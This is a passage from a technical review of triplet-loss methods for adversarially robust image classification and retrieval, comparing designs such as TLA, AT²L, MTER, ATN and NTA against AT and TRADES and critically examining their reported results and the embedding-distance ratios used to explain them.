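S_an and S_ap are the anchor's cosine similarities to the negative and the positive, and p is the strength of the entanglement. For a very close negative, the geometric effect makes ΔS_an tiny. The second part of the sum can then outweigh it and move the negative closer to the anchor. In numerical simulations, such triplets drifted towards the point where all three embeddings coincide. When Xuan and colleagues trained a real network on the hardest negatives, triplets moved the same way within the first dozen iterations.

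For hard triplets, their remedy is to push the negative away without pulling the positive closer. On a dataset of hotel photographs, the top search result was then correct 29.24% of the time, up from 18.78% with semi-hard negatives. Gains on four other datasets ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Hard negatives can therefore be very useful if training avoids the collapse.

Adversarial training makes the problem worse because an attack turns easy triplets into hard ones. Researchers repeatedly ran into this when they tried to make image-retrieval systems robust. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that a direct adaptation of Mądry and colleagues' method made the training loss diverge, possibly because the adversarial examples were too strong. Training did converge with an attack that pushes an embedding as far as possible from its original position.

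*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) limits the attack in another way. The attack changes the positive and negative images so that their embeddings move towards each other, and the network learns to separate them. The attack stops once the embeddings coincide, when the triplet loss equals the margin. A fully collapsed network has the same loss, so collapsing would not reduce the loss on these triplets.

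Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, argue that defences of this kind learn inefficiently from weak attacks. They instead set a target for a triplet's hardness, D(a, p) − D(a, n), and run the attack until the triplet reaches that target. Hardness is above zero when the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, adjust the limit to the state of the network during training. They compute a version of hardness that gives more weight to images close to the anchor, and stop strengthening the attack when this hardness reaches zero. They also alternate between attacking the anchor and attacking the other two images. On a dataset of bird photographs, their method scored 51.6% on a robustness measure they designed, compared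 with 47.2% for Zhou and Patel's method and 40.3% for the 2021 method. On unattacked images, their method was as accurate as Zhou and Patel's, with a correct top result in 34.9% of searches.

Unlike these retrieval methods, TLA has a classification loss, which helps prevent collapse. If all CIFAR-10 images had the same embedding, the network would give them all the same class probabilities, and its average cross-entropy could not fall below ln 10, about 2.30. In the worked example, collapse would reduce the weighted triplet loss by only 2 × (0.19 − 0.03) = 0.32. The protection is weaker at the start of training, when the cross-entropy is already close to 2.30.

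Mao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Even with a pool of 2,000, the CIFAR-10 model classified 87.45% of natural images correctly, which a collapsed network could not do. They also trained an MNIST model with a margin of zero. A collapsed network would then have a triplet loss of zero, the lowest possible, but their model still reached 96.60% robust accuracy.

### Weight, margin and layer

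That zero-margin model comes from MNIST experiments in which Mao and colleagues varied one setting at a time. The scores are robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. The margin and layer experiments used λ₁ = 2.

| Setting | Robust accuracy for each value |
|---|---|
| Triplet weight λ₁ | 0: 94.82%; 0.025: 96.31%; 0.5: 96.96%; 1: 96.57%; 2: 96.72%; 4: 96.26% |
| Margin α | 0: 96.60%; 0.025: 96.47%; 0.05: 96.72%; 0.1: 96.36%; 0.2: 96.35% |
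| Layer | lower: 96.14%; middle: 96.48%; second-to-last: 96.72%; class scores: 96.34% |

The largest change by far comes from adding the triplet loss at all. A weight of 0.025, a twentieth of the MNIST setting, adds 1.49 points, and the best weight adds 2.14. Part of that gain may come from the norm term. The score for λ₁ = 0 is identical to that of the AT baseline, so it probably comes from the same model, which doesn't use the norm term. The models with a positive λ₁ do use it.

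Changing the margin had little effect. The scores for the best and worst margins differ by 0.37 percentage points, or 37 of the 10,000 test images, and sampling error alone is around 0.2 points for each score. *Triple Down on Robustness* (2025), a later comparison of triplet designs, used a margin of 0.6 with cosine distance and found in early tests that values between 0.1 and 0.7 did not affect performance. It also selected negatives differently, training on every triplet with a positive loss instead of using only the nearest negative for each anchor.

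The second-to-last layer gave the best result, as Mao and colleagues had expected, but it was only 0.38 points better than using the class scores. Even the worst choice, a lower layer, was 1.32 points above the baseline.

Mao and colleagues recommend a margin between 0.01 and 0.1 and a triplet weight between 0.5 and 2, and describe the method as insensitive to the exact values. Their weight for Tiny ImageNet, 0.2, is below that range. They did not publish the same experiments for CIFAR-10. The triplet weight there is four times the MNIST weight, and two models with the same pool size differed by more than a point.

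## Which image in the triplet should be adversarial

A training method can use the adversarial image as the anchor, the positive or the negative in a triplet. TLA uses it as the anchor, and so do two other methods from 2019. Li, Yi and colleagues introduced AT²L ("adversarial training with triplet loss") in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, and Zhong and Deng introduced MTER ("margin-based triplet embedding regularization"). In *Triple Down on Robustness*, Joos and colleagues later compared an adversarial anchor (Anchor-To-Negative, or ATN) with an adversarial negative (Negative-To-Anchor, or NTA).

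The designs also differ in how they choose the other two images, which are natural in every case:

| Design | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA | adversarial image | another image of its true class | nearest pool image of a different class |
| TLA, switched | natural image | adversarial image of the same class | image of a different class |
| AT²L | adversarial image | its own natural version | random image of its false class |
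| MTER | adversarial image | its own natural version | the image that the attack steered towards |
| ATN | adversarial image | image of its true class | image of its false class |
| NTA | natural image | image of the same class | adversarial image that the network assigns to the anchor's class |

The place matters because the triplet loss pushes each of the three embeddings in a different direction. With squared Euclidean distance, and as long as the loss is above zero, a training step tends to move them as follows:

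- the anchor a moves in the direction p − n, towards the positive and away from the negative;
- the positive p moves in the direction a − p, towards the anchor;
- the negative n moves in the direction n − a, away from the anchor.

The triplet loss pulls an adversarial anchor back towards its true class and pushes it away from another class in the same step. It only pulls an adversarial positive towards the anchor, and only pushes an adversarial negative away from it. In NTA, the triplet loss therefore does not pull the attacked image towards its own class, so the cross-entropy loss has to do that.

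### Attacking the positive instead

Mao and colleagues attack the anchor because the triplet loss uses it in both distances, to the positive and to the negative. They add that an adversarial image tends to lie near the boundary between its true class and the class it is mistaken for, which makes it informative for both. To test the choice, they trained models with the anchor and the positive switched.

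| Dataset and attack | Plain AT | Adversarial positive | Adversarial anchor (TLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 87.14% | 86.19% | 86.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | 45.72% | 49.70% | 51.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD, 20 restarts | 45.21% | 49.15% | 50.03% |
| MNIST, 100-step PGD, 20 restarts | 93.87% | 95.64% | 96.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20-step PGD, 20 restarts | 19.25% | 20.50% | 20.47% |

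The adversarial anchor did better on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the two designs tied on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with restarts, though, the switched model still beat plain AT by 3.94 points, compared with 4.82 for TLA. The 0.88-point difference could be chance, since two TLA models with the same pool size had differed by more than that. The gap was much larger on adversarial images computed on a different network, where TLA classified 70.63% correctly, the switched model 61.67% and plain AT 62.83%.

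In their work on image retrieval, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) formulated a separate training problem for attacking each member of the triplet. They chose to attack the positive because attacking the anchor or the negative can make the distance between them very small, which can make training unstable. On product photographs, their triplet model found a correct top result for 39.3% of attacked images, up from 0.2% for an undefended model. Accuracy on natural images fell from 69.6% to 64.0%.

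That drop is modest compared with those of other retrieval defences, which lose about 15 to 26 points on natural images from this dataset and a set of bird photographs, according to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026). But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of image, because Panum and colleagues allowed changes of 0.01 of the full range, about a third of the 8/255 that the later methods used, and did not train models with an adversarial anchor or negative.

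### AT²L: a negative from the class the attack reached

In AT²L, the anchor and the positive come from the same picture. If an attack makes the network mistake a cat for a dog, the anchor is the attacked cat image, the positive is the original image, and the negative is a random dog image from the batch. Pulling the anchor towards the positive resembles the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, which also ties an attacked image to its original. TLA's positive is a different picture from the same class, so TLA also pulls the attacked image towards the rest of its class.

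Li and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any coordinate of the last fully connected layer's output. They keep the cross-entropy loss on both natural and adversarial images. They train in rounds, each time attacking the whole training set and then retraining on the natural and attacked images together. Within a round, the adversarial images become outdated as the weights change.

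They tested AT²L on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of cat and dog photographs, and varied the attacks used in training. The "gradient-based" set consists of FGSM, a version of it aimed at the least likely class, and ten-step versions of both. The "optimisation-based" set is the C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies after ten rounds, converted from the published error rates:

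| Attack in the test | Attacks in training | Without triplet loss | AT²L |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient-based | 49.7% | 58.2% |
| FGSM | C&W | 18.1% | 37.2% |
| FGSM | both | 36.3% | 55.7% |
| C&W | gradient-based | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| C&W | C&W | 57.0% | 64.3% |
| C&W | both | 38.9% | 55.6% |

In five of the six comparisons, the triplet loss added between 7 and 20 points. In the sixth, models trained on gradient-based attacks had almost no robustness to C&W, with or without the triplet loss, and scored about the same as the undefended network (0.8%). Results were similar on MNIST and the cat and dog photographs. Training on triplets built from weak adversarial images apparently does little to make the network robust to stronger ones.

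None of these figures is comparable with TLA's. For the gradient-based attacks, Li and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 0.3, the usual value for MNIST, on every dataset, but FGSM takes only one step. C&W has no fixed limit, so it should fool any classifier every time. The 64.3% in the table therefore probably means that the search stopped early. Natural accuracy fell from 92.6% to about 92% after training, a much smaller drop than Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained against PGD.

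### Gains on top of broken defences

Li and colleagues also added their triplet term to three existing defences. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Randomisation resizes and pads the image at random before classification. Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest picture a generative network can produce.

Thermometer encoding, randomisation and Defense-GAN all work mainly by denying the attacker a useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already shown how to get around this. When computing gradients, their attack replaces any step that lacks a usable derivative with a smooth approximation, and if the defence is random, it averages the gradients over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for thermometer encoding and for randomisation. For Defense-GAN it fell to 55%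 on MNIST, and the ideal attack would have reduced it to 0% if the generator had no imperfections.

Li and colleagues did not use these adapted attacks. They report, for example, that adding the triplet term to thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 cut errors under a many-step attack from 20.9% to 13.4%. On one ImageNet network with randomisation, it cut errors under FGSM from 19.0% to 8.3%. When an attack fails for lack of a useful gradient, a lower error rate may mean only that the gradient has become even less useful.

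In Li and colleagues' tests of thermometer encoding with the triplet term, single-step FGSM caused errors on 15.1% of CIFAR-10 images, while the many-step attack caused errors on only 13.4%. Athalye and colleagues list a better result from the single-step attack as one sign that the many-step attack is stuck, because many small steps should do at least as well as one large one. The 0% accuracy they report is for thermometer encoding alone. Li and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, so their models probably had some real robustness, but the published tests don't isolate the triplet term's contribution.

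### MTER: steering towards a chosen image

Zhong and Deng use an attack that ignores class labels. In each epoch, they split the classes at random into sources and targets and pair each source image with a target image. They then look for the small change Δ that brings the source's embedding as close as possible to the target's, as Sabour and colleagues had done with their guide images. The triplet term penalises the result:

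[m + |E(xₛ + Δ) − E(xₛ)|² − |E(xₛ + Δ) − E(xₜ)|²]₊

Here E is the embedding scaled to length one, xₛ the source, xₜ the target and m the margin. The attack shortens the same distance that the loss is then meant to lengthen. The only other term in the loss is the cross-entropy on natural images, so any robustness must come from the triplet term.

TLA's attack targets the cross-entropy loss instead of the triplet loss, so it doesn't guarantee a harder triplet. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* describes a similar mismatch, in which an attack that only shifts embeddings as far as possible can lower the triplet loss as well as raise it. Triplets whose loss falls to zero stop contributing to training, and the gradients of others may point the wrong way. TLA partly avoids this problem by picking the nearest negative after the attack.

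Zhong and Deng's most striking numbers come from MNIST, with a limit of 0.3:

| Training | Natural images | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.6% | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| MTER | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.7% |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without the random start, and here it took about 80 steps. MTER scored 98.7% against it and the baseline 3.1%, but the baseline had trained only on single-step FGSM images. It became better at classifying those than natural images and had almost no defence against an attack that takes many small steps. On the same dataset, Mao and colleagues' AT baseline, which had trained on 40-step PGD, scored 95.95% under 40-step BIM, and TLA scored 97.32%. The networks differ, but a baseline trained on a strong attack would have closed most of MTER's lead.

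The white-box BIM test probably overstated MTER's robustness. Accuracy was lower under FGSM than under BIM, the same reversal as with thermometer encoding. MTER also scored lower on BIM images that Zhong and Deng computed on other networks (97.3% to 97.5%) than when the attacker could use the model's gradients (98.7%). An attacker with more information should do better, so Athalye and colleagues treat this too as a sign of misleading gradients. The differences are only one or two points, though, and accuracy stayed high even under the transferred attacks.

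The face-recognition experiments in the same paper have a fairer baseline. Zhong and Deng fine-tuned networks on images from an iterated feature attack, with and without MTER. They then tried to disguise 13,233 photographs as each of five target people. A disguise succeeded if its embedding came closer to the target's than the system's threshold for a match. With a limit of 10/255, an iterated attack succeeded this often:

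| Fine-tuning dataset | No defence | Adversarial fine-tuning | MTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 100.0% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 100.0% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M | 100.0% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

MTER still helped a lot on two datasets, but barely helped on MS1M, which has far more people. At a limit of 5/255 on VGGFace2, the baseline was slightly better, with 5.5% of disguises succeeding against it compared with 6.1% against MTER. The attack in this test targets the same distance that MTER trains on, so the results are better evidence about matching faces than about assigning classes.

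### Robust and non-robust features

The 2019 methods all came with an intuition about class boundaries, but none came with a prediction of what would happen if the negative were the adversarial image. Joos and colleagues derive a prediction from a theory of why adversarial images exist.

The theory comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and with every feature scaled to have mean zero and variance one, a feature is

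- *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it correlates with the true class;
- *robust* if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each image;
- *useful but non-robust* if it correlates with the class on natural images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, so a network will rely on both. To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a frog labelled "truck", yet a new network trained only on these images classified natural test images well. The small changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify real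 trucks.

### The case for an adversarial negative

From this theory, Joos and colleagues argue as follows:

1. An embedding A splits into a robust part Aᵣ and a non-robust part Aₙᵣ, and the split is the same for all images.
2. Distances add up over the two parts: D(A, B) = D(Aᵣ, Bᵣ) + D(Aₙᵣ, Bₙᵣ).
3. A successful attack gives an image the non-robust features of the false class and leaves its robust features with the true class.
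4. ATN and NTA triplets have the same robust parts, so only the non-robust parts decide whether a triplet is hard, semi-hard or easy.
5. ATN therefore produces mostly hard triplets. NTA produces hard and semi-hard ones in equal numbers, and more semi-hard ones as the network becomes robust.
6. Semi-hard triplets make for more stable training, so NTA should give more robust networks.

If P stands for features of the anchor's true class and N for features of the other class, the triplets look like this:

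| | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATN, robust part | P | P | N |
| ATN, non-robust part | **N** | P | N |
| NTA, robust part | P | P | N |
| NTA, non-robust part | P | P | **P** |

In ATN, the anchor's non-robust part matches the negative's and differs from the positive's, which makes the triplet hard. In NTA, the non-robust parts all match, so they don't make either distance larger than the other. Joos and colleagues also suggest that, because non-robust features don't distinguish the three NTA images, the network has to use robust ones to lower the loss.

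### Testing the argument

The claim that distances add up is correct. Joos and colleagues use cosine distance, which for embeddings of length one equals half the squared Euclidean distance. This is a sum over coordinates, so if the coordinates are divided into any two groups, the contributions of the two groups add up to the total distance.

Robust and non-robust features may not separate cleanly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argue that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Joos and colleagues accept that a clean split is a simplification, but reply that an attack alters entangled features too, and that the altered features contribute as much to the distance as the original ones did. They may be right, but if one coordinate mixes both kinds of feature, an attack on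 it also changes the part that the argument holds fixed.

The definition of a robust feature does not support the claim that robust features stay with the true class. It only requires a feature to stay positively correlated with the class under attack, on average over all images. A feature whose average value falls from 1.0 to 0.3 under attack still counts as robust, even though the embedding has moved a long way. On individual images, the feature may even change sign. This matters for ATN and NTA because both use only successful attacks, which are likely to come from the images whose robust features were weakest.

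Some attacks may work without inserting features of the false class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also say their results do not rule out the second kind.

The weakest step is the one that drops the robust parts. A triplet counts as hard when this holds for the whole distances:

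D(aᵣ, pᵣ) + D(aₙᵣ, pₙᵣ) > D(aᵣ, nᵣ) + D(aₙᵣ, nₙᵣ)

In their appendix, Joos and colleagues split this into two inequalities, one for each part, and then discard the robust one because it is the same for ATN and NTA. But one sum can exceed another without doing so in both parts, and a term that two designs share can still decide the type of triplet in each. Suppose the distances are these:

| | Anchor to positive | Anchor to negative |
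|---|---|---|
| Robust parts, both designs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Non-robust parts, ATN | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Non-robust parts, NTA | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole distance, ATN | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole distance, NTA | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The ATN triplet is hard if only the non-robust parts are counted, because 0.3 exceeds 0.1. When the whole distance is counted, its negative is farther away than its positive, so it is semi-hard with the paper's margin of 0.6. The NTA triplet is also semi-hard with that margin. It would be easy with a margin of 0.3, although easy triplets should be rare according to the argument.

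The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that ATN triplets are harder than NTA triplets, if the robust parts really are the same. Those parts then cancel when the two designs are compared. In the example, the anchor-to-positive distance minus the anchor-to-negative distance is −0.2 for ATN and −0.4 for NTA. We can't tell from this how many triplets of either design fall into each category.

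Joos and colleagues checked the prediction by counting hard and semi-hard triplets on the test sets during training. ATN consistently gave more hard than semi-hard triplets, and NTA gave roughly equal numbers, especially late in training. This fits most of the prediction, but not the expected shift towards semi-hard triplets as the network becomes more robust.

The same counts would follow from geometry alone, so they can't confirm that robust and non-robust features are the cause. An ATN anchor has crossed the boundary into the negative's class, so it will usually be closer to the negative than to the positive. In NTA, the network assigns all three images to the anchor's class, so neither the positive nor the negative is clearly closer to the anchor.

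The intuition about forcing the network to use robust features can also support ATN. There, the anchor's non-robust features point to the wrong class and raise the loss directly. The network can lower the loss by giving those features less weight, which is what a defence should encourage.

It is also unclear whether semi-hard triplets are better here. The advice to use them comes from FaceNet, which had no classification loss to prevent collapse. Joos and colleagues did not train an ATN model on semi-hard triplets only. Doing so would have separated the effect of hardness from the effect of which image they attacked.

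An adversarial positive is another test of the theory. If the attack moves the positive into the negative's class, the two images have the same non-robust features, so again those features don't bring the anchor closer to either one. Joos and colleagues leave this design for future work but say it should behave like NTA. If so, it should also do better than an adversarial anchor, but it did slightly worse in Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Their attack did not aim at the negative's class, so this is only mild evidence against the theory.

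### Results with standard adversarial training

The experiments are stronger evidence than the argument because Joos and colleagues trained all their models in the same way and tested them with AutoAttack. They used a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes), and a ResNet-50 for 170,000 face photographs of 500 people from VGGFace2. They trained for 150 epochs using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

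The plain AT baseline gives equal weight to the cross-entropy terms for natural and adversarial images. The triplet models add a triplet loss with five times the weight of either term, computed on every hard or semi-hard triplet in the batch that has a successfully attacked image in the required position. ATN is therefore a general version of the adversarial-anchor idea. It differs from TLA, which also trains on images that the attack failed to push into another class.

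Joos and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest robust accuracy from each run. They don't mention using separate validation images to choose it. If they used the test images, all the scores will be somewhat too high, though the procedure doesn't obviously favour one design.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 85.91% | 44.31% |
| | AT + ATN | 86.03% | 46.19% |
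| | AT + NTA | 87.49% | 47.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 53.59% | 18.56% |
| | AT + ATN | 55.28% | 19.41% |
| | AT + NTA | 55.54% | 19.58% |
| VGGFace2 | AT | 79.66% | 22.13% |
| | AT + ATN | 79.58% | 24.73% |
| | AT + NTA | 80.36% | 25.11% |

Both designs raised robust accuracy on all three datasets. NTA improved on plain AT by 3.17 points on CIFAR-10, 1.02 on CIFAR-100 and 2.98 on VGGFace2. Natural accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary images, also rose.

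The evidence that NTA beats ATN is weaker. Its lead in robust accuracy is 1.29 points on CIFAR-10, 0.38 on VGGFace2 and 0.17 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 lead is 17 of 10,000 test images, while sampling error on each score is about 0.4 points. NTA led on all three datasets, which is some evidence in its favour, but the tables give a single figure per model and no measure of variation between runs. Either design gives most of the improvement on each dataset.

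### Results with TRADES

Joos and colleagues then added the same triplets to TRADES, which already penalises disagreement between a natural image and its attacked copy.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.00% | 52.27% |
| | TRADES + ATN | 83.03% | 49.61% |
| | TRADES + NTA | 80.16% | 45.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 54.12% | 21.46% |
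| | TRADES + ATN | 54.87% | 21.43% |
| | TRADES + NTA | 55.17% | 21.95% |
| VGGFace2 | TRADES | 70.96% | 35.99% |
| | TRADES + ATN | 47.81% | 35.04% |
| | TRADES + NTA | 47.76% | 35.09% |

On CIFAR-10, adding triplets to TRADES lowered both natural and robust accuracy. NTA did the most damage, reducing robust accuracy by almost seven points. On VGGFace2, robust accuracy fell by about one point and natural accuracy by 23. However, attacks fooled those networks on only about a quarter of the faces they had classified correctly, compared with half for plain TRADES.

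The results differ on CIFAR-100, and the paper describes them inconsistently. One paragraph says that adding ATN or NTA caused a large drop in natural and robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, but the table shows no such drop on CIFAR-100. Natural accuracy rose by 0.75 points with ATN and 1.05 with NTA, while robust accuracy was flat with ATN and rose by 0.49 with NTA. The paper's next paragraph reports the NTA gains correctly, but its conclusion again says that triplets do not improve TRADES.

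The CIFAR-10 result also counts against the explanation by triplet types. Joos and colleagues report that under TRADES, too, ATN gave more hard triplets and NTA a more even mix. If the even mix made a network robust, NTA should have been the better addition, but it scored 4.32 points below ATN. The weight of the triplet loss may have contributed to the damage. With TRADES, they set it to half the weight of the main loss. They report no other values, and a smaller one might have done less harm.

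Plain TRADES was more robust than AT with NTA on every dataset, by 4.79 points on CIFAR-10, 1.88 on CIFAR-100 and 10.88 on VGGFace2. In these experiments, switching from AT to TRADES therefore improved robustness more than adding either kind of triplet to AT. However, TRADES was less accurate than AT with NTA on natural images, by 3.49 points on CIFAR-10, 1.42 on CIFAR-100 and 9.40 on VGGFace2.

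## What the triplet loss does to embedding geometry

Robust accuracy gives little information about where the embeddings of attacked images end up. Mao and colleagues added the triplet loss to change those positions. They claim that TLA brings attacked images closer to natural images of their true class, and that the attacked images which still fool the network lie at the edge of the false class rather than in its middle. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, most attacked trucks could stay close to natural trucks while the few that the network mistakes for birds land in the middle of the bird class.

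### The t-SNE plots of TLA

Mao and colleagues repeated their plots for a CIFAR-10 model trained with TLA. In the plot of attacked deer, the deer now form one cluster instead of a separate group for each false class. In the plot of trucks mistaken for birds, the attacked trucks lie along the edge of the bird cluster but are still distinguishable from the natural birds. Their plots for other pairs, such as frogs mistaken for horses, look similar.

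The plots can suggest both claims but can't settle them, because t-SNE draws outliers next to clusters and does not preserve distances.

In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a contrastive loss, which compares each image with many positives and negatives at once. They made similar plots of 1,000 natural and 100 attacked images, with a third axis for the entropy of the network's prediction. This entropy doesn't depend on t-SNE and is high when the network is unsure of the class. In an undefended network, the attacked images had low entropy, so the network was confidently wrong. Under AT, they were scattered at random inside the clusters. With the contrastive loss, they lay at the clusters' boundaries and had higher entropy than natural images.

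High entropy shows that an attacked image is close to the boundary between classes, but not that it is an outlier, since many natural images are also close to a boundary.

### Two distance ratios

To measure the positions without a plot, Mao and colleagues defined two ratios. For a class k, let Nₖ be the natural images of that class and Aₖ the adversarial images that the network wrongly assigns to it. The false-class ratio for class k is

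rₖ = (mean of D(a, n) over all a in Aₖ and n in Nₖ) / (mean of D(n, n′) over all pairs of different images in Nₖ)

where D is the angular distance from the triplet loss. Averaging rₖ over all classes gives r. The true-class ratio r′ has the same form, but Aₖ then contains the adversarial images made from natural images of class k, whether or not they fool the network. A good defence should have a high r and a low r′.

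Suppose the distances between three natural bird images are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. The network mistakes one attacked truck image for a bird, and its distances from the three bird images are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, an average of 0.25. The false-class ratio for birds is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. If natural truck images are also 0.20 apart on average, and the attacked truck image is 0.40 from them on average, the true-class ratio for trucks is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.

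A ratio of 1 does not place an image at the centre of a class. It is the score of a typical natural image. The score at the centre follows from a short calculation. For embeddings scaled to length one, the angular distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, provided that no two embeddings are more than 90 degrees apart. Let m be the mean of a large class's scaled embeddings, and V the mean squared distance of its natural images from m. Then, for an attacked image a,

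mean distance from a to the class = (|a − m|² + V) / 2

mean distance within the class = V

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives |a − m|² / V = 2r − 1. An image at the centre of a tight class would have r of about 0.5. At r = 1, the mean squared distance of attacked images from the centre is the same as that of natural images of the class, and at r = 1.5 it is twice as large. The same conversion works for r′.

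### Distance to the true class

These are the values of r′, where lower is better:

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Undefended | AT | ALP | TLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.03 | 1.071 | 1.004 | 1.006 | 1.005 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.159 | 1.042 | 1.068 | 1.072 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.604 | 1.342 | 2.313 | 1.191 |
| CIFAR-10, 25/255 | 3.682 | 1.714 | 3.796 | 1.491 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 1.319 | 1.053 | 1.040 | 1.044 |
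| Tiny ImageNet, 25/255 | 1.480 | 1.204 | 1.151 | 1.174 |

On CIFAR-10, TLA brings attacked images closer to their true class. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their mean squared distance from the class's centre is 6.2 times that of natural images in the undefended model, 1.7 times with AT and 1.4 times with TLA. AT alone produces 94% of the drop in this ratio, r′, between the undefended model and TLA.

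On the other two datasets, methods other than TLA have the lowest r′: AT on MNIST and ALP on Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues write that TLA also brings attacked images closer on Tiny ImageNet, which is true compared with AT but not with ALP.

A lower r′ also doesn't reliably go with higher robust accuracy. Among the three defences on MNIST at 0.3, the lower the r′, the lower the accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, ALP's r′ is much worse than AT's at 8/255, and slightly worse than the undefended model's at 25/255. Yet ALP was more accurate than AT under 20-step PGD, by 0.8 to 2.8 points depending on the number of restarts. This is surprising because r′ includes the attacked images that a network still classifies correctly. Those images should be closer to their true class than the misclassified ones, so r′ should improve somewhat whenever robust accuracy does.

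The mismatch may come from the denominator of r′. If two networks move attacked images equally far, the one with tighter natural classes has the higher r′. ALP's 2.313 could therefore reflect tight classes as well as large movements. Only the ratios are published, not the two distances used to calculate each one, so we can't tell.

The ratio also ignores the distance to other classes. Bui and colleagues make this criticism, writing that closeness to the true class is "only one side of the coin", though they don't discuss r, which does measure distance to the false class. In their experiments, AT made images of the same class much more similar than in an undefended network, but it also drew different classes together. An attacked image can then be close to both its true class and another class.

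They propose a different ratio, which divides the mean distance between natural and attacked images of the same class by the mean distance between those of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.64 for AT, 0.63 for an earlier defence of theirs called ADR, 0.49 for the contrastive loss and 0.48 for a version that selects its positives and negatives. Robust accuracy rose as the ratio fell, but not in proportion. Going from AT to ADR lowered the ratio by 0.01 and added 3.4 points under PGD, while going from ADR to the contrastive loss lowered it by 0.14 and added 1.2 points.

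With the contrastive loss, images of the same class were much farther apart than under AT, but this ratio still fell because the distances between classes grew even more. A triplet loss could have the same effect, so its positive term, though called "pull", won't necessarily make classes tighter.

Attacked images can also be close to their true class because the network has not learned to separate the classes. Su and colleagues tracked the angle between the mean embeddings of natural and attacked training images during adversarial training. The angle grew at first and shrank later. They argue that a network early in training has barely formed any classes, so an attack has little effect on the embeddings. The attack can move images from one cluster to another only once the natural clusters emerge. The same effect may explain why the undefended Tiny ImageNet model, which gets almost every attacked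 image wrong, has an r′ of only 1.319, lower than TLA's r′ on CIFAR-10 at 25/255.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* compares a wider range of training methods, covering supervised, self-supervised and contrastive training. It reports that networks are more robust when their representations of attacked and natural images are more similar, particularly near the end of the network. But robustness does not require tight, matching clusters, since TRADES gives robust networks without them.

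### Distance to the false class

The claim about the edge rests on r, where higher is better:

| Dataset and perturbation limit | AT | ALP | TLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.03 | 1.288 | 1.398 | 1.810 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.308 | 1.394 | 1.847 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.053 | 1.038 | 1.093 |
| CIFAR-10, 25/255 | 1.007 | 1.210 | 1.390 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 0.9949 | 0.9905 | 0.9937 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 25/255 | 0.9656 | 0.9722 | 0.9724 |

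Mao and colleagues report no values for the undefended model, so only the plots support their original observation that attacks on such a model put images in the middle of the false class. For AT, the plots show most of the attacked trucks inside the bird cluster, but r is 1.053, which means that misclassified images are on average slightly farther from the false class's centre than that class's natural images are.

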